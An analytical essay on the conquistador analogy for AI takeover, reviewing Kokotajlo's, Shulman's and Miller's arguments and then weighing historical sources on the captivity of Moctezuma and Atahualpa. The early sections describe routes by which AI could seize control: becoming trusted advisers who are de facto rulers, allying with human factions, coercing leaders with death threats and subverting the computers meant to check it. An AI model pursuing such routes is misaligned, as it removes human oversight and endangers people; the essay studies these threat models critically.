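# Moctezuma and Atahualpa as precedents for AI ruling through human figureheads

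## The argument from the conquistadors to AI

Writers on AI risk have turned to the Spanish conquest of the Americas for evidence on an old political question: whether a weak outsider can run a state through its leader. In 1519 Hernán Cortés, with about 500 men, took the Aztec ruler Moctezuma into his quarters in the middle of Moctezuma's own capital. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro, with 168 men, seized the Inca ruler Atahualpa. By the Spanish accounts, each commander then issued orders to an empire of millions through a captive ruler, meaning a head of state whom an outside force holds while his subjects still obey him. (Historians dispute whether Moctezuma was a captive at all for much of that time.)

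Since 2020, the two conquests have served as precedents for AI takeover, in which AI systems gain control over human societies against people's will. The argument is that Cortés and Pizarro each conquered an empire far stronger than his own force, so perhaps an AI could also take over from a weaker position by working through people who already hold power.

### The two conquests in outline

The Aztec empire of central Mexico was a collection of city-states dominated by Tenochtitlan, an island city of more than 200,000 people. Each city-state had its own ruler, or tlatoani, and Moctezuma was tlatoani of Tenochtitlan. Many subject cities resented Aztec rule, and the neighbouring state of Tlaxcala had never accepted it. The Spanish drew their local allies from among them, and these states and factions fought or worked alongside the Spanish for their own reasons.

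The Inca empire, which ran along the Andes, was much larger and had one supreme ruler, the Sapa Inca. When Pizarro arrived, Atahualpa had just defeated his brother in a civil war, and an epidemic had spread through the empire.

| Date | Events |
|---|---|
| 1519 | Cortés lands in Mexico, gathers local allies on his way inland, enters Tenochtitlan and takes Moctezuma into his quarters. |
| 1520 | Tenochtitlan rises against the Spanish. Moctezuma dies, and Cortés escapes the city with heavy losses. |
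| 1521 | Cortés returns with about 1,000 Spaniards and a vast army of local allies, and takes Tenochtitlan. |
| 1532 | Pizarro ambushes Atahualpa and captures him. |
| 1533 | Pizarro executes Atahualpa and occupies Cuzco, the Inca capital. |
| 1536 | Manco Inca, whom the Spanish had made Sapa Inca, rebels and fails to retake Cuzco. |
| 1572 | The Spanish crush the last Inca resistance. |

Moctezuma had been dead for more than a year when Tenochtitlan fell. Whatever Cortés gained by holding him captive, it was an army of local allies that took the city.

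### Kokotajlo's case

In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, a blog post for the research group AI Impacts published on 29 February 2020, Daniel Kokotajlo set out the comparison that later writers have repeated. He acknowledged that he was not a historian and had not investigated the cases in detail, and he thought they were suggestive about AI rather than proof.

He was arguing against a simple model of conquest that he had heard from other people who think about AI, including Katja Grace and Paul Christiano. On this model, a would-be conqueror needs more power than the rest of the world combined. A very large state might start with much of that power, but an AI starts in a laboratory with little money and no army. To outgrow everyone else, it would need an explosive gain in intelligence in one place, or technology against which no defence exists. If this model is right,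 anyone who expects many developers to advance side by side can mostly stop worrying about a takeover by a single AI.

Kokotajlo answered with counterexamples. Besides Cortés and Pizarro, he cited Afonso de Albuquerque, a Portuguese commander who seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean between 1506 and 1513, usually with about a thousand European soldiers. Afonso's enemies had gunpowder and, in several battles, more cannon than he did. He had no help from plague or civil war, so his case is useful against the objection that disease explains the American conquests.

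Kokotajlo had not heard of Afonso until the morning he wrote the post. He guessed from Cortés and Pizarro that the period would contain another such conqueror, went looking, and found one. This is some evidence for his argument, though he was likely to find a successful conqueror by searching for one. When a listener later asked about conquistadors who failed, he guessed that between half a dozen and a dozen parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and starved. They had no other empire on the Aztec or Inca scale to attack. The cases therefore show that a conquest of this kind can happen, but they provide very little evidence about how often an attempt would succeed. Kokotajlo claimed only that it is "occasionally possible".

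Kokotajlo attributed the conquests partly to technology. Steel armour, horses and gunpowder were new to the Aztecs and Incas and helped the Spanish win battles. But armoured men still died, and gunpowder was scarce. Kokotajlo doubted that 500 local warriors would have taken Mexico if Cortés had given them all his equipment, trained them to use it expertly and left, even though they would have known the country far better than Cortés did.

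Kokotajlo thought the missing factor was strategic and diplomatic cunning. The conquistadors knew when they could get away with breaking their word and which outrages people would tolerate. They were good at winning allies and at talking their way out of situations they could not have fought their way out of. He attributed this skill to practice rather than genius, because it would be strange for one small region to produce so many brilliant commanders at once. The Spanish had already conquered the Canary Islands, the Portuguese had spent more than a century taking ports around Africa, and Pizarro could learn from Cortés. The Aztecs and Incas had no comparable experience of Europeans. Kokotajlo called this explanation a non-expert guess, and the thought experiment supports it only to the extent that the reader shares his intuition about those 500 warriors.

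From the three cases he concluded that a small force can sometimes conquer large parts of the world quickly, despite four handicaps:

1. It has a minuscule fraction of the world's resources. Cortés landed with roughly a thousandth of the troops that Tenochtitlan had. An AI could likewise begin with almost nothing.
2. Its technology and cunning are better than its opponents', but not by that much. An AI might therefore need no swarms of self-replicating machines. Better software for drones, missile defence, cyberwarfare and propaganda could be enough, and it would not have to be able to persuade anyone of anything.
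3. It knows very little when it starts. Cortés set out on rumours of a wealthy empire. An AI that got out of its training environment knowing only a few general facts could still be dangerous if it learned quickly.
4. It is disunited. Cortés had to defeat a Spanish force that came to arrest him, and Pizarro's conquest turned into a civil war among the Spanish. Rival AIs might also win while competing fiercely with each other.

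The argument is least developed on disunity. Kokotajlo asked why no Aztec or Inca leader played the Spaniards off against one another and won. He attributed this partly to cunning but to "mostly other things", which he left vague.

### Takeover as persuasion

Kokotajlo gave a short talk on the same material, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, on 28 June 2020. He argued that military takeover is a diplomatic process in which the conqueror convinces people to obey, and he offered this as a replacement for the model he was attacking. The conqueror persuades people partly by beating rivals in battle and partly by offering a better Schelling point than they do. A Schelling point is an option that people settle on without any agreement, because each expects the others to choose it. A city that hates paying tribute to Tenochtitlan will still hesitate to revolt alone, but it becomes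 much more willing once there is an obvious newcomer for all the discontented cities to gather around.

The conqueror also doesn't have to defeat everyone at once. Each victory brings allies for the next battle, and enemies may change sides with or without a fight. By Kokotajlo's figures, Cortés had between 80,000 and 200,000 allied warriors at the final assault on Tenochtitlan, so the Spaniards made up about one per cent of their own army. In the discussion after the talk, one commenter compared the process to an epidemic, arguing that past some threshold, the extent of the conquest depends more on how many people there are to conquer than on the size of the conqueror's original advantage. This is a better reply to the "more power than everyone else combined" view than the bare list of cases, because it explains that the extra power comes from the people who join.

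### What the argument says about figureheads

Very little of this concerns figureheads, people who keep the title and outward authority of an office while someone else decides. The post gives Moctezuma's captivity one line, in which Cortés takes the emperor hostage in his palace, "indirectly ruling Tenochtitlan through him". It has slightly more on Pizarro, who uses his hold over Atahualpa to stay alive and to order the Incas about for some months (the Inca evidence bears on how well those orders worked). After Atahualpa's death, the Spanish go on ruling through puppets, chiefly Manco Inca.

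Kokotajlo's post has only one sentence on AI. It asks readers to picture a war between humans and other humans who have AI advisers. The side with the advisers wins, and "somehow by the end of the conflict" the advisers have become de facto rulers. They then use the humans who obey them to put down rebellions by the humans who don't. The post doesn't explain how the advisers come to give the orders. That step matters most here, because winning a war doesn't by itself put the winning side's advisers in charge.

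In the discussion of the talk, one participant pointed out that the conquistadors mostly left native power structures in place in the years just after the conquest. They did not at first speak the languages, so they worked through local elites and took over the existing systems of tribute and forced labour. Another participant replied that an outsider in this position has only loose control, because he has few connections to the informal networks through which a state runs. Both points seem right. Ruling through other people's institutions takes few resources, but the ruler often can't tell how faithfully the people in them are carrying out his orders.

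### Three routes to control

The conquistador argument runs together three ways in which an outsider might gain control, and they depend on different things.

One is coercing a leader. The outsider makes the leader give orders by holding him captive or threatening something he cares about. Cortés did this to Moctezuma, if the Spanish accounts are right, and Pizarro did it to Atahualpa. This works only while the leader fears the outsider enough to comply and the subjects keep obeying the leader. They may stop if they decide that the outsider is dictating his orders.

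Another is advising a free leader, who follows the outsider's recommendations willingly, perhaps because earlier ones turned out well. If he stops judging them for himself, he has become a figurehead, possibly without noticing. The outsider depends on trust rather than force, and on the leader having no better source of advice.

The last is allying with a faction. The outsider joins one side of an existing quarrel, and the people on that side do most of the fighting for their own ends. The outsider doesn't need to control anyone's leader. The danger to the allies comes after the victory. In Mexico, by Kokotajlo's account, the Spanish then broke their treaties and asserted power over the whole region.

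The historical support for the three routes is uneven. The Spanish brought down Tenochtitlan by allying with a faction. They tried coercing a leader in both empires, but how well this worked needs a closer look. Manco Inca's case falls between these two routes, since the Spanish first worked with him as an ally and then treated him as a puppet. Neither Cortés nor Pizarro rose to power as a trusted counsellor, so the conquests offer no real example of advising a leader. Yet this is the route that Kokotajlo's sentence about AI advisers brings to mind, and it looks most like the way people use AI.

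### Later versions

Carl Shulman, a researcher on AI risk, gave a fuller version of the argument in June 2023, when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed him for *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*. Shulman credited the analogy to an OpenAI employee he did not name. The description fits Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI and founded the AI Futures Project by the time Luisa Rodriguez interviewed him for *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027* (2025).

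Shulman drew mainly on the conquistadors' strategy of allying with a faction. The Spanish would have perished in a straight fight, but they could win local battles, so they became the nucleus of a coalition made up overwhelmingly of locals. They then gradually subjugated their allies too. He thought it plausible, and more so because of this precedent, that human factions trying to do the best for themselves would do "much of the work of subjugating humanity". He added that an AI that can make its allies much stronger needs fewer of them.

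He also described how an AI might coerce a head of government. If it had broken into enough computer systems, it might know where the leader was at a given moment, and could credibly threaten that he would die that day unless he cooperated. The AI could also offer countries behind in the AI race advanced technology in return for infrastructure under its control. Patel doubted that any government would be stupid enough to accept. Shulman replied that each government would have to consider the chance that another would.

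Shulman's AI is much stronger than Kokotajlo's, however. In his scenario, AI systems have already subverted the computers meant to keep them in check, and they may be able to make biological weapons that could kill most of humanity. That advantage is much larger than an edge that is "not that much better". Shulman uses the conquistadors mainly to support his account of how the human factions behave, and much less to support the claim that a modest advantage is enough.

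James Miller, an economist at Smith College, published *Cortés, AI Risk, and the Dynamics of Competing Conquerors* on the forum LessWrong on 2 January 2024. He returned to the conquistadors in January 2026 with *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, a long list of historical analogies that he wrote with extensive help from AI. Some of these are better models for advising a leader than the conquistadors are. One is the British East India Company, which began as a trading firm and ended up collecting taxes and running a state. Miller used it as a model for how AI systems brought in to manage logistics or finance could gradually gain practical control without a coup.

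He was more explicit than anyone before him about the role of institutions in Pizarro's conquest. He wrote that an invader needs to capture only "a few critical levers of power", after which the society's own means of coordination serve the invader. Yet in the same passage he described Pizarro as rapidly dismantling the command structures that held the empire together. These claims are hard to reconcile, because a chain of command is useful to whoever has captured it only as long as people keep obeying it. Within a year of seizing Atahualpa, Pizarro had killed him and needed another Sapa Inca to replace him.

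## What the sources say about Moctezuma's captivity

The story of Moctezuma's captivity comes mainly from two Spaniards who took part in it. Cortés wrote his version in 1520, in a letter to the Spanish king, Charles V. Bernal Díaz del Castillo, one of Cortés's soldiers, wrote a much longer history in the 1560s, as an ageing landholder in Guatemala. In both versions, the Spanish seize Moctezuma within days of arriving in Tenochtitlan, and he goes on giving orders for months. Historians have disputed this account since the 1940s.

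### The seizure

In *Second Letter of Hernando Cortés to Charles V*, Cortés wrote that he decided to take Moctezuma captive six days after entering Tenochtitlan on 8 November 1519. He feared for the Spaniards' safety because they were "somewhat troublesome and difficult to please" and Moctezuma could wipe them out if they annoyed him. He also expected Moctezuma's subject lands to submit more easily once he had Moctezuma in his power.

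Cortés found a pretext for seizing Moctezuma in events on the coast, where a lord named Qualpopoca had killed some Spaniards, apparently on Moctezuma's orders. Cortés posted guards at the street corners, went to the palace and told Moctezuma that he didn't believe the accusation. Moctezuma sent men with his seal to fetch Qualpopoca. Cortés then asked Moctezuma to live in the Spanish quarters until his name was cleared, and promised that he would keep his servants, his authority and his full liberty. Moctezuma agreed after a long discussion, which Cortés left out of his account as "scarcely material to the case".

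In *Spaniards Put Moctezuma under House Arrest*, Díaz del Castillo gives more detail about the discussion that led to Moctezuma's captivity. Cortés had brought five armed captains. He told Moctezuma to go with them quietly and said the captains would kill him at once if he cried out. Moctezuma answered that nobody could give him such an order. After more than half an hour, one of the captains lost patience and shouted that they should either seize him or stab him. Moctezuma asked the interpreter, Doña Marina, what the captain was saying. She advised him to go quietly, or he would die where he was. He offered a son and two daughters as hostages in his place, and asked what his chiefs would say if they saw the Spaniards take him prisoner, but Cortés refused. When Moctezuma gave in, the Spaniards asked him to tell his guards that he was going of his own free will, on the advice of the god Huitzilopochtli.

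If Díaz remembered this correctly, both men understood that Moctezuma's authority depended on hiding the threat.

### Orders from the Spanish quarters

The pretence worked at first. When Moctezuma's nobles and nephews came to ask whether he wanted them to attack, he told them he was happy to spend some days with the Spaniards, according to Díaz del Castillo. When signs of trouble appeared in the city, he sent orders forbidding any disturbance. Twenty great chiefs and his councillors stayed with him. Ambassadors still brought him tribute, and he carried on his usual business.

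Qualpopoca arrived two or three weeks later with his sons and fifteen other men. Cortés wrote that they at first denied acting on Moctezuma's orders, and then, when he was about to burn them alive, said that Moctezuma had ordered the killings. He burned them in a public square and put Moctezuma in irons for part of the same day. Cortés reported no disturbance. Afterwards he announced that Moctezuma would remain head of his government, provided he acknowledged the Spanish king as his superior.

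Moctezuma then supplied much of what Cortés asked for. His officials took Spaniards to gold-bearing rivers in several provinces. His painters produced a map of the coast by the next day, and within two months his workers had set up a farm with 2,000 cacao trees for the Spanish king. His help was much less useful beyond the empire's borders. Two independent rulers were willing to receive the Spaniards but not the Mexica (the people of Tenochtitlan) travelling with them, because the Mexica were their enemies.

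The clearest case of control through Moctezuma is the capture of Cacama, the ruler of Texcoco, a powerful city across the lake. Cacama had stopped obeying after Moctezuma's imprisonment, and he told Moctezuma and Cortés that if they wanted anything from him they could come and get it. When Cortés asked what to do, Moctezuma advised against war as too dangerous and turned instead to several of Cacama's leading men whom he was supporting in Tenochtitlan. They lured Cacama to a meeting in a lakeside palace that canoes could pass under, seized him and took him across the water to Cortés. Cortés put him in irons and, on Moctezuma's advice, appointed a new ruler who did as he was told.

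If this episode happened as Cortés described, it shows how useful a captive ruler could be. Cortés had no agents in Texcoco and no plan of his own, so he relied on Moctezuma for both. But the episode also shows that other lords had begun to stop obeying Moctezuma because he was a captive.

According to Cortés, Moctezuma assembled the lords of the neighbouring cities a few days later and wept as he told them to obey Charles V and pay Cortés the tribute they had previously paid Moctezuma himself. A notary recorded their oath. Cortés then asked for gold, and Moctezuma sent out collectors, with Spaniards accompanying each party. The king's fifth of the melted gold came to 32,400 pesos, which implies a total of about 162,000.

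Some details don't fit well with the story that Moctezuma was a prisoner. Cortés wrote that he offered Moctezuma his freedom several times and that Moctezuma turned it down, partly because he could put off unwelcome requests from his lords by telling them he was not free. Moctezuma also went on excursions outside the city with five or six Spaniards and at least 3,000 of his own men. It is hard to see how so few guards could have held him if he had wanted to leave, unless he feared what the other Spaniards would do afterwards.

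### The revolt

In the spring of 1520, a second Spanish force of about 800 men landed on the coast under Pánfilo de Narváez. Diego Velázquez, the governor of Cuba, had sent them to stop Cortés, who had sailed without Velázquez's permission. According to reports that reached Cortés, one of Moctezuma's governors gave Narváez gold on Moctezuma's behalf, and Narváez sent word that he would free Moctezuma and leave the country. So even by Cortés's own account, Moctezuma was secretly conducting diplomacy while a prisoner.

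Cortés marched to the coast, captured Narváez in a night attack and took over his army. He had left a garrison in Tenochtitlan under Pedro de Alvarado. In late May, Alvarado's men massacred Mexica celebrating a religious festival at the main temple, and the city rose against them. Cortés told the king that the inhabitants had planned to destroy the garrison while the Spaniards were fighting each other. But *Rendición, convivencia y muerte en Tenochtitlán* (Molina Villeta, 2024) quotes Juan Cano, a Spaniard who later married Moctezuma's daughter Isabel and who blamed Alvarado.

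The besieged garrison wrote to Cortés that they would all die unless Moctezuma ordered the attacks to stop. When Cortés returned on 24 June, Moctezuma asked to see him. Díaz del Castillo reported that Cortés refused to be civil to "a dog who was dealing secretly with Narváez" and demanded that Moctezuma reopen the market. Cortés's captains reminded him that without Moctezuma they would all have been dead.

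Within days the Spaniards were desperate, and Cortés wanted Moctezuma to go up on the roof and call off the war. In Díaz's version, Moctezuma replied that he could do nothing, because his people had already chosen another ruler. The new ruler was Cuitláhuac, the lord of Iztapalapa, whom Cortés had earlier described as Moctezuma's brother. Moctezuma went up anyway. Four chiefs came close enough to talk, wept for him and asked his forgiveness, but told him that they had promised their gods to fight until every Spaniard was dead. A volley of stones and darts followed. Three stones and an arrow hit Moctezuma, who refused treatment and died.

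In Cortés's shorter account, Moctezuma himself asked to speak to the crowd. A stone struck his head, he died three days later, and the fighting only grew worse.

### Who killed him

Restall (2020), in *The Murder of Moctezuma*, argues that the Spanish captains killed Moctezuma themselves. His best evidence is the fate of the other captive rulers. Nobody disputes that the Spaniards killed Cacama and the ruler of Tlatelolco, along with others, shortly before they fled the city. Restall finds it absurd to claim that the same men wept over Moctezuma while killing his fellow rulers. He also points out that the story of Moctezuma's stoning grew over time. Cortés blamed no one in particular, later writers blamed rebels, and by the seventeenth century some had made Moctezuma a Christian martyr.

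Several sources that drew on Nahua informants (Nahuatl speakers of central Mexico, including the Mexica) contradict the claim that a thrown stone killed Moctezuma. Diego Durán, a Dominican friar who grew up among Nahuatl speakers, recorded that the Mexica found Moctezuma stabbed to death, with the wound from the stone already healed. In the Codex Ramírez, a manuscript of about 1586, Moctezuma had been dead for more than five hours when the stone hit him. But Nahua tradition is not unanimous. Diego Muñoz Camargo, a historian from Tlaxcala, accepted the stoning, and the Florentine Codex, the best-known Nahua history of the conquest, doesn't name a killer.

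Grunberg (2022), reviewing Restall's *Cuando Moctezuma conoció a Cortés*, objects that the Spaniards had every reason to keep Moctezuma alive, because only he could have offered them a way out. That would be persuasive if Moctezuma had still been in command, but he could no longer have offered a way out if Díaz is right that the Mexica had already replaced him. Molina Villeta also doubts that Cortés would have killed his only ally, but thinks the question is almost impossible to settle because there were so few witnesses. Who killed Moctezuma matters less for the question of rule, because the Mexica had stopped obeying him before he died.

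### The case against an early arrest

For centuries, most historians accepted Moctezuma's submission and looked for its cause in his character or in God's plan. *Historias de la conquista* (Pastrana Flores, 2009) describes how Antonio de Solís credited divine providence in the seventeenth century and Manuel Orozco y Berra called Moctezuma a coward in the nineteenth. In 1944, Henry Wagner questioned the story itself. By Molina Villeta's account, Wagner thought Moctezuma's months with the Spaniards looked more like a period of trust and games than a captivity. The Spaniards were constantly nervous, and human sacrifice continued in the city. Wagner suspected that other chroniclers agreed with Cortés because they had drawn on Francisco López de Gómara, Cortés's chaplain, who published a triumphant history in 1552.

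In 1966 John Elliott examined the speeches in which Moctezuma hands over his empire. He noticed echoes of the coming of the Messiah, and thought Cortés had used his knowledge of the Bible to compose a scene that perhaps never took place.

Cortés had a strong legal motive for inventing Moctezuma's surrender. Townsend (2003), in *Burying the White Gods*, explains that Cortés was technically a traitor because he had left Cuba without permission, and that Charles V could annex only lands that submitted voluntarily or that he won in a just war. If Moctezuma had sworn loyalty before the revolt, then the Mexica who fought Cortés in 1520 were rebels, and Cortés had a right to make war on them. This motive is a good reason to doubt the surrender but a weaker reason to doubt the arrest, since a commander could hold a hostage without any surrender. Still, a peaceful arrest did help Cortés present Moctezuma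 as a ruler who accepted Spanish authority.

In 1995, Francis Brooks made the most detailed case against an early arrest. He argued that if Cortés had captured the emperor and controlled his capital in November 1519, he would have written to the king at once. Instead, he waited until after the Spanish had lost the city. Cortés said he was waiting for his ships to come back from Spain so that he could send the news and the gold together. Townsend, who largely follows Brooks, replies that Cortés had men who could have built another ship.

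Brooks also found that Cortés contradicts himself, describing Moctezuma as a prisoner at one moment and in control the next. This is weak evidence, because anyone trying to rule through a captive would want him to appear to be in control. Contradictions between the witnesses are stronger evidence. Francisco de Aguilar, another conquistador, recalled that he and Andrés de Tapia had gone to the coast to investigate the killings that led to the arrest, but Tapia wrote that Cortés sent Indians. Cortés claimed that he saw no human sacrifice while he was in the city, but Díaz wrote that Moctezuma never stopped his daily sacrifices. Tapia also recalled that Cortés let no one go further than a musket shot from their quarters without permission, which is odd if the Spaniards controlled the city.

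Townsend estimates that there were about 500 Spaniards in a city of 250,000 people. Restall thinks the city held only about 60,000, though Grunberg says Restall gives no proof for this figure. Even if the lower figure is right, the Spaniards and their few thousand Tlaxcalan allies were heavily outnumbered, and the Spaniards depended on their hosts for food.

Brooks therefore moved the arrest to April 1520, when Narváez arrived and Cortés suddenly needed a hostage. Townsend supports this date with testimony from later court cases, in which witnesses swore that Spanish soldiers had watched Moctezuma day and night at about that time. Durán wrote that the captivity lasted eighty days, and counting back from Moctezuma's death in late June also puts the arrest in April.

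### The Nahua accounts

The earliest surviving Nahua account, the Annals of Tlatelolco, dates from about the mid-1540s. In it, the Spanish detain Moctezuma only after Cortés learns that he must leave for the coast. Until then, the city supplies them with food, water and firewood, as it would any honoured guests.

The Florentine Codex is later and much closer to Cortés's version. Nahua students of the friar Bernardino de Sahagún compiled it from interviews with elderly men. In it, Moctezuma welcomes Cortés to his throne, the Spanish seize him the day they arrive, and they put him in chains once the revolt breaks out. He keeps giving orders, but the nobles no longer obey. Townsend doubts the early part, because the men the students interviewed would have been young warriors in 1519 and couldn't have known what happened inside the court. The nobles' disobedience is easier to believe, since ordinary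 fighters would have seen it.

Durán also came across a painting and some old men's reports in which Moctezuma left that first meeting with shackles on his feet. He found this hard to believe, because no conquistador he had met would admit it.

### Guest, ally or prisoner

Restall's 2018 book, *When Montezuma Met Cortés*, went further than Brooks. Cañizares-Esguerra summarises its argument as being that Moctezuma was nobody's puppet or prisoner. On this view, he drew the Spaniards into the city and kept them near his zoo and gardens as curiosities, to add to his prestige. This theory of what Moctezuma wanted is much more speculative than the case that the surrender never happened, and a reviewer in Letras Libres (2019) called it inventive. In his 2020 essay, Restall accepts that the Spanish did put Moctezuma in chains, but only in May or June 1520.

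Grunberg replies that many archival documents from witnesses contradict Restall on the imprisonment, though he names none of them in the review. Testimony that Moctezuma was a prisoner doesn't by itself show when he became one, and the testimony of the court witnesses Townsend cites is consistent with an arrest in April. Grunberg also thinks Moctezuma's submission to the king is very probably false. The best evidence for a November arrest is that four participants (Cortés, Díaz, Tapia and Aguilar) describe one. Díaz followed Gómara closely, but Tapia wrote before Gómara published, so Wagner's suspicion is no reason to dismiss Tapia's account.

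Molina Villeta accepts much of what these men wrote but thinks historians have misread it. He argues that they describe a pact in which Moctezuma changed residence, kept his power and chose an alliance because he expected more Spaniards to come. In a 1534 statement, Cortés avoided the word "arrest" and spoke of friendship. Moctezuma's daughter Isabel, through her husband, told the Crown in 1547 that her father had received Cortés in peace, and did not mention imprisonment.

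These documents also have problems. Cortés had faced a formal charge in 1529 of mistreating Moctezuma, so by 1534 he had a reason to play down the arrest, though in 1520 he had a reason to boast about it. The descendants were asking the Crown for property and pensions, and their claim was stronger if Moctezuma had been a willing and loyal vassal. Even so, a 1576 family petition that Molina Villeta also quotes lists imprisonment among the things Moctezuma suffered for the king. If the death threat Díaz reports is genuine, Moctezuma couldn't refuse the pact. Molina Villeta himself calls the alliance "forced".

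### Whether Cortés governed through him

If the Spanish did seize Moctezuma in November, Cortés held him captive for about six months before the revolt. In that time he obtained gold, maps and a compliant ruler in Texcoco, a great deal for 500 men, but he was making demands more than governing. Moctezuma and his council continued to run the empire, and Cortés followed their business through two interpreters, one translating Nahuatl into Maya and the other Maya into Spanish. He had little way of knowing what else Moctezuma was ordering. Moctezuma still made most of the decisions himself, so he was not really a figurehead.

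If Brooks's dating is right, Cortés ruled through a captive Moctezuma for only a few weeks. Moctezuma would have provided the maps and much of the gold earlier, as a host managing dangerous guests, and Cortés would have taken him captive as an emergency measure when facing enemies on two sides. Restall's version leaves even less time for rule through a captive, because open war was starting or had already begun by the time the Spaniards put Moctezuma in chains.

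If Molina Villeta is right that there was a pact, Cortés had real influence over a ruler who could still judge whether the alliance suited him. Moctezuma's case would then be a poor example of coercing a leader and a somewhat better example of bargaining with one.

There is good evidence that Moctezuma was a prisoner by the time of the revolt, but much weaker evidence that Cortés controlled him through the winter. The evidence is weakest that Cortés ruled an empire through him, which is the claim that matters most to the AI comparison. Cortés lost any authority he had through Moctezuma when the Mexica chose another tlatoani (ruler).

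## Atahualpa's captivity and the puppet Incas who followed

Nobody disputes that Atahualpa was a prisoner. Francisco Pizarro seized him at Cajamarca, in the northern highlands of Peru, on 16 November 1532 and held him for about eight months. During that time Atahualpa's orders still moved gold, generals and armies across the Andes, so his captivity is a better test than Moctezuma's of whether an outsider can run an empire through its ruler. But Atahualpa was also finishing a civil war, and some of his orders served his own interests more than Pizarro's.

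Most of the evidence comes from three men on Pizarro's side. Hernando Pizarro, his brother and fellow commander, described the capture in *Letter to the Royal Audience of Santo Domingo*, which he wrote in November 1533 while travelling to Spain. *An Account of the Conquest of Peru*, by Pizarro's secretary, Pedro Sancho, covers the execution and the march south. Its translator warns that Pizarro inspired the account to win back the Spanish king's favour. Pedro Pizarro, a cousin who was Pizarro's teenage page at the time, gives the fullest account in *Relation of the Discovery and Conquest of the Kingdoms of Peru*, but he finished it only in 1571.

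### The ambush at Cajamarca

The civil war began after smallpox killed the Sapa Inca Huayna Capac. His son Huáscar took the throne in Cuzco, while another son, Atahualpa, stayed in Quito in the far north and refused to come to court. According to Pedro Pizarro, Huáscar lost the nobles' support by threatening to bury the mummies of past rulers and confiscate their estates, which many of the nobles lived off. By the time the Spanish came inland, Atahualpa's generals Chalcuchima and Quizquiz had defeated Huáscar's army and captured him. Pedro Pizarro thought that without this war the Spanish would have needed a thousand men, when they could not have raised five hundred.

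Atahualpa thought the Spaniards were harmless. An envoy he sent to inspect them on the road counted about 190 men and called them frightened robbers. Atahualpa later told his captors that this man had promised to defeat them all with 200 Indians. He therefore left the mountain passes open, although Hernando Pizarro admitted that a force there could easily have stopped the Spanish. The night before the meeting, according to Pedro Pizarro, Atahualpa sent 20,000 men with ropes to catch the Spaniards when they ran away. Atahualpa seems to have come to Cajamarca expecting a surrender.

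Atahualpa had more than 40,000 warriors in camp, by Pedro Pizarro's estimate, against Francisco Pizarro's 168 men, but he left the armed men outside the town. Hernando Pizarro wrote that Atahualpa entered the square with five or six thousand people, who carried only small darts and slings under their shirts. This is believable, because a Spanish commander had reason to make the enemy sound more dangerous.

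The Spaniards were hiding in the long buildings around the square. A friar came out to preach and handed Atahualpa a religious book, which he threw on the ground. Pizarro then gave the signal, and the Spaniards attacked with cannon, trumpets and cavalry whose horses wore bells to frighten the crowd. The people fled in such a crush that they broke down part of the wall. When the Spaniards killed the men carrying Atahualpa's litter, others took their places, until the attackers tipped the litter over. Pizarro wanted Atahualpa alive and was wounded in the hand by one of his own soldiers while protecting him.

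The army outside did nothing, which is harder to explain. Hernando Pizarro gave nightfall as the reason, but the camp was still full the next morning, and the people went home when Pizarro told them to. Kokotajlo guesses that the soldiers feared the strange weapons and feared endangering their ruler's life. Both are plausible. The ambush had also killed the lords around the litter, who might have taken charge, and Atahualpa did not want to order an attack that could get him killed.

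Pedro Pizarro's account gives another reason why Atahualpa was not replaced. Survivors told his generals in the south that he was dead, and the generals didn't know what to do. The obvious replacement was Huáscar, who was their prisoner, but they had treated him too badly to risk freeing him. Then messengers arrived to say that Atahualpa was alive and wanted treasure. The Mexica, by contrast, had been able to replace Moctezuma when he stopped being useful to them.

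### Whose orders they were

Atahualpa himself proposed the ransom the next day because he expected to die. Pizarro had announced on the road that he was coming to help Huáscar. By Hernando Pizarro's measurements, the room Atahualpa promised to fill with gold was 17 or 18 feet wide and 35 feet long, and within two months the gold was to reach a line one and a half times the height of a man. Another Spaniard who was there gave the room's size as 22 feet by 17. According to Pedro Pizarro, Atahualpa also promised to fill a larger hall twice with silver.

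The ransom took much longer than two months to collect. Sancho put the total after refining at about 1,320,000 pesos of gold and 50,000 marks of silver, or roughly six tonnes of gold and more than eleven of silver. The Spanish gained enormously, but the ransom also kept Atahualpa alive, and he paid much of it with other people's property. More than 500 gold plates came from walls in Cuzco, the capital of the brother he had just defeated. He also sent the Spanish to Pachacamac, a coastal shrine whose oracle had wrongly predicted that he would defeat them.

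Pizarro held Atahualpa responsible, on pain of death, for the safety of the parties that collected the gold. Atahualpa replied that nobody would dare harm them while he lived, and nobody did. Hernando Pizarro set out with about thirty men. Towns along the road welcomed them with dancing and supplied food and fuel from state stores, whose keepers recorded each withdrawal on knotted cords. Two or three other Spaniards travelled to Cuzco with an Inca nobleman who passed on Atahualpa's commands. Quizquiz, who held the city with an army, handed over the gold.

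This is the best evidence in either conquest that a captive ruler's orders could work at a distance. They worked less well at Pachacamac. Hernando Pizarro noted that the coast paid its tribute to the shrine there rather than to Cuzco, and the shrine's priests had hidden most of the treasure before he arrived. Atahualpa could command his own officials much more reliably than he could command an institution with its own income and followers.

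Huáscar's death was much less welcome to Francisco Pizarro. He had told Atahualpa to have Huáscar brought to Cajamarca alive, and had threatened to kill Atahualpa if Huáscar died. A living rival would have given the Spanish someone else to bargain with. In Pedro Pizarro's version, Atahualpa tested the threat by weeping and pretending that his captains had already killed Huáscar without his knowledge. Francisco Pizarro told him not to worry. Atahualpa then ordered his men to kill Huáscar, and they did.

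The weeping scene may be embellished, since Pedro Pizarro wrote it down nearly forty years later. Another early Spanish account says Huáscar's guards killed him when they learned of Atahualpa's capture, without an order from Cajamarca. But Hernando Pizarro also wrote, within a year of the event, that Atahualpa ordered the killing to stop Francisco Pizarro from restoring Huáscar. Two of Huáscar's captains, who were also Atahualpa's brothers, died in a similar way. Atahualpa publicly begged Francisco Pizarro not to let them travel to Cuzco. The Spanish could not check the messages Atahualpa sent from captivity, and by Pedro Pizarro's account he secretly had the two men killed on the road.

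The summoning of Chalcuchima did serve the Spanish. He was Atahualpa's most important general, and he was at Jauja, between Cajamarca and Cuzco, with an army that one report put at 35,000 men. Hernando Pizarro went there to fetch him. By Hernando's account, Chalcuchima put him off several times and came only when he saw that Hernando was determined to bring him. Pedro Pizarro wrote that Chalcuchima came because Atahualpa had ordered it. This is the better explanation, because a few dozen Spaniards had no obvious way to force out a general with an army that size. When Chalcuchima reached Cajamarca, he entered Atahualpa's room barefoot with a burden on his back, as custom required, and kissed Atahualpa's feet in tears. The Spanish then held both the ruler and the general best placed to rescue him.

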